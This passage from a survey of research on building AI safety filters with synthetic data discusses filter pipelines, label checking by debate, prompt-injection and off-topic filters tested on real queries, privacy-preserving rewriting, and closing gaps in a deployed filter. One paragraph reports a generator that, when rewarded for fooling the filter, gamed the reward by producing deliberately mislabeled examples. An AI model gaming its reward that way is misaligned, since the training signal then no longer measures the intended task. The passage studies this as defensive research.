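If one model generates only a narrow range of attacks, other models may produce some of those it misses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes filters for agents that can use tools. The developers listed 185 kinds of risk, such as stealing passwords or deleting files, and asked each of 74 open models to write risky messages and hard negatives for every kind. They used some of the results as seeds for another round and translated the examples into 132 other languages.

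The pipeline removes near-duplicates separately among the risky and the harmless messages, so it never compares the two messages in a pair. This avoids what happened with the shop's two kettle messages, when a similarity filter dropped the contradictory one because it resembled the ordinary one.

Other steps probably remove some edge cases. A second model labelled every example, and the pipeline discarded any whose label differed from the generator's. A third model repeated the check at the end. For the test sets, seven models voted, and the developers discarded examples without a clear majority. These rules reduce labelling mistakes, but they also remove hard-to-classify messages of the kind real users will send.

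The developers tested the filters on their own synthetic messages and on items from five public benchmarks, which they converted to single messages and translated. They did not use live traffic. The following rates for messages to an agent are derived from the published scores for the largest filter, which has 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
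|---|---|---|
| The developers' synthetic messages | 98.6% | About 4% |
| Items from public benchmarks | 97.6% | About 33% |

The filter still caught nearly everything on the outside test, but its false alarms became about eight times as common. It had the highest F1 score of any filter compared, 91.3, so the increase reflects a hard test rather than an unusually bad filter. Some of the "harmless" items may also be mislabeled, since models assigned the labels. Even so, the increase is a reason to distrust a false-alarm rate measured only on data from the pipeline that produced the training data.

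It is also unclear how much the 74 generators helped, because the developers did not vary the number of generators. They did compare the first and second rounds of data, and found that using both usually worked slightly better than using either alone.

### Debating the label

When a generator writes an example near a rule's boundary, the example can easily fail to match its intended label. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate to try to catch these mistakes. The pipeline starts with a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model lists the ways cases can vary, using verbalized sampling to find less obvious ones, and then writes an example meant to fall just on one side of the rule.

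An "advocate" model always argues for the intended label. Two judge models evaluate its argument and each other's for up to two rounds. If both accept the label, the example enters the training set. If not, the generator revises the example using their objections, and the pipeline drops it after too many failures.

One rule in the experiments requires a special reply when a customer sends the same message three times. In one generated example, a customer asks whether adding bets to a combined wager would raise the payout, then whether it would lower the payout, then whether removing bets would lower it. These were intended to count as different questions, but the judges disagreed with one another, so the generator replaced one with a clearly different question. The revised example has a more reliable label but is less of an edge case, and a real customer could easily send the original version.

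Checking labels made a large difference. In one comparison on human-made test examples, a model reached 85% accuracy after training on examples checked by debate and 58% after training on unchecked ones. Accuracy was 53% after training on examples that a single model had generated, criticized and revised.

Mazza and Levi also measured coverage more directly than most developers do, by having a language model judge whether each test example matched at least one variation on the list. Longer lists covered more test examples and led to higher accuracy, with diminishing returns. The check is useful, but it depends on the test set containing the cases that matter.

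The tests used human-made examples, many from existing benchmarks, and synthetic ones that a person had checked. None came from live traffic. The table compares GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 1,000 BARRED examples, with the larger GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

| Task | Trained nano, human-made | Trained nano, synthetic | GPT-4.1, human-made | GPT-4.1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 96% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
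| Employee privacy | 87% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| Following instructions in a plan | 93% | 98% | 80% | 58% |
| Spotting health advice | 89% | 99% | 85% | 97% |

On privacy and health advice, GPT-4.1 also did much better on the synthetic examples, so they seem to have been easier in general, even though the pipeline was supposed to produce borderline cases. On plans, GPT-4.1 did much worse on the synthetic examples, while the trained model did better on them. The trained model may have learned some patterns specific to the generator along with the rule. It still beat GPT-4.1 on all four human-made sets, so the training was useful. It is still unknown how the trained model would handle real customers, whose difficult messages may not resemble the synthetic or the human-made examples.

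### Filters tested on real queries

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested two filters for JPMorgan Chase only on real queries that people had labelled. One filter checked queries to a search engine for prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions. The other checked for off-topic questions to a chatbot about cash management.

Their unsafe training examples were synthetic. To make them realistic, they gave a second model one real query and one generated query, asked it to tell which was which, and used its explanations to improve the generator's prompt. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. The last row is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe queries in the test sets.

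| Filter | Prompt injection | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples from the improved prompt | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Trained on examples from the first prompt | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Approving every query | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The prompt injection filter worked well on real queries, which supports using synthetic data. But with the first prompt, the off-topic filter was barely better than no filter.

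The training data may explain this. Every safe example was a real query and every unsafe one was synthetic, so a filter could separate them by recognizing a language model's style. A similar shortcut weakens some preference pairs for safety. This shortcut would not work on real queries, because none of them have that style. Making the synthetic examples harder to recognize as synthetic would make the filter rely more on their content. Lakara and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the off-topic test had only 46 unsafe queries.

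Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They trained a small filter on existing datasets, then on 10,000 synthetic examples from a generator fine-tuned on cases that were difficult for the filter. F1 rose on three test sets but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. However, a measure of how well the filter ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones rose on ToxicChat from 0.74 to 0.78. So the filter had become better at ranking these prompts, but its threshold no longer suited those users. Adjusting the threshold on real conversations, as Anthropic's researchers did, might have reversed the drop in F1.

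Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator directly for examples that the filter got wrong. The generator soon began to produce safe text labeled unsafe and unsafe text labeled safe, examples that were difficult only because their labels were wrong.

### Rewriting real data

A developer can also keep real examples and have a model change only the parts that make them unsuitable. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, tested this at Google DeepMind as a way to use data that contains private or toxic material. (This is not the group behind *Artificial Hivemind*.)

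For each real item $x_i$, the aim is to find a rewritten item $y_i$ that solves

$$\min_{y_i}\; \Delta(x_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(y_i)=1$$

where $h(y_i)=1$ means that the new version meets the requirement, such as containing no private information, and $\Delta$ measures how much has changed. In practice, the researchers put the requirement into a prompt and had a language model rewrite the items one by one. For the shop, a model could replace a customer's name and address but leave the confusing account of what happened to the parcel.

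To test the effect on diversity, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages to remove toxic content. The messages came from a 4chan discussion board notorious for racist and sexist posts. The model also wrote 100,000 conversations without seeing these messages. The diversity scores come from samples of 10,000.

| Conversations | Shared two-word sequences (lower is more varied) | Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Average toxicity score |
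|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0037 | – | 0.19 |
| Rewritten | 0.0038 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Freely generated | 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The freely generated conversations shared about three times as many two-word sequences as the rewritten ones, which were nearly as varied as the originals. In a map of the embeddings, the free conversations formed several dense clusters, while the other two sets were more spread out. The comparison somewhat favors rewriting, because the free conversations came from direct prompting without the methods that add variety. The researchers also didn't check whether particular rare subjects survived, so the comparison measures diversity but not coverage.

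In one test of how much useful information survived, they invented 10,000 companies, each with a publicly known chief executive and a confidential successor, and trained small models to answer questions about the companies.

| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |
| Redacted by a commercial detector | 0% | 0% |

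Rewriting removed all the private facts that the model could otherwise repeat, but the model lost roughly a fifth of its accuracy on public facts. The detector removed every personal name, including the public ones, which left the model nothing useful to learn.

On a separate test with 108 types of private information, rewriting caught 99% of the private items, compared with 53% for the detector. But about a fifth of its changes in the numerical categories were unnecessary. For example, it altered a scientific measurement that looked like an identity number. In code, it sometimes replaced variable names, which could break the program. These errors matter for rare cases because an unusual but harmless detail may look like a mistake or a secret. Length can also cause losses, as it did with the long hospital notes.

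After training on the rewritten 4chan posts, a model answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals. This is encouraging, but Gemini had picked the facts while rewriting the posts, so the questions couldn't cover any facts that Gemini had overlooked.

Rewriting also removes rare cases if the requirement targets them. If the shop asked a model to make its logs less toxic, the model would turn a furious customer with a strange complaint into a polite one with the same complaint. An agent trained on the rewritten logs would get no practice with furious customers. The shop would do better to remove only the private details.

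Computation is a smaller obstacle. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting could take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data, though developers can reuse the rewritten data and smaller models can do much of the rewriting.

### Foreseen and unforeseen cases

A written policy covers only the rare cases that someone has foreseen. Rewriting real data can also preserve unforeseen ones, like the pasted receipt, but only if they already appear in that data. A new shop with no customers therefore can't use this method.

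*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this difference on real conversations. It describes a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to banks and other businesses. The original version was trained on about 200,000 examples. Soon after it went into use in March 2026, customers' traffic included harmful subjects that its training had not covered.

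Sangfor's security team confirmed each gap and supplied at least 30 examples with a description. Language models then wrote about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject, all the harmless examples were hard negatives, which closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, advice against gambling was written as a counterpart to requests for help with gambling. The next version of the filter was trained on all the examples that the current version misclassified or classified with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones.

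The table shows F1 scores on test sets drawn mostly from real traffic. The middle column gives the filter's score after earlier rounds of training on other gaps.

| New subject | Original filter | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about national territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| False claims that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |

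These results strongly support using synthetic data for known cases. The filter caught 99% of gambling requests, up from 43%, and its false alarm rate on that test fell from 18% to 1.5%. Scores on general safety benchmarks changed little. But training on other gaps had helped only slightly with gambling, so the improvement depended on someone noticing that gambling was missing.

Ming and colleagues also built a detector that can find subjects nobody has named. It uses embeddings to measure how far each real message is from its ten nearest training examples, and keeps the message if it is further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours. It then groups similar messages and sends a group to the security team once it has at least 30 members. Very rare subjects take a long time to reach that number. If a subject appears in one message in 10,000, the shop would need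 about 300,000 messages to collect 30 examples, even if the detector flagged every one.

The detector looks for unusual meaning because a new kind of harm may have ordinary wording. A competing method, AdaptiveGuard, retrains a filter when it detects unusual inputs, but neither kind of false claim ever triggered it. Ming and colleagues don't report how many gaps their own detector found first. They say they learned of new harmful subjects mainly from customers, for example when a bank noticed requests that the filter had let through.

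Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of the 15 gaps it worked on. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The security team had examples of the attack, but the generators wrote the language poorly, and people had to take over after two failed attempts.
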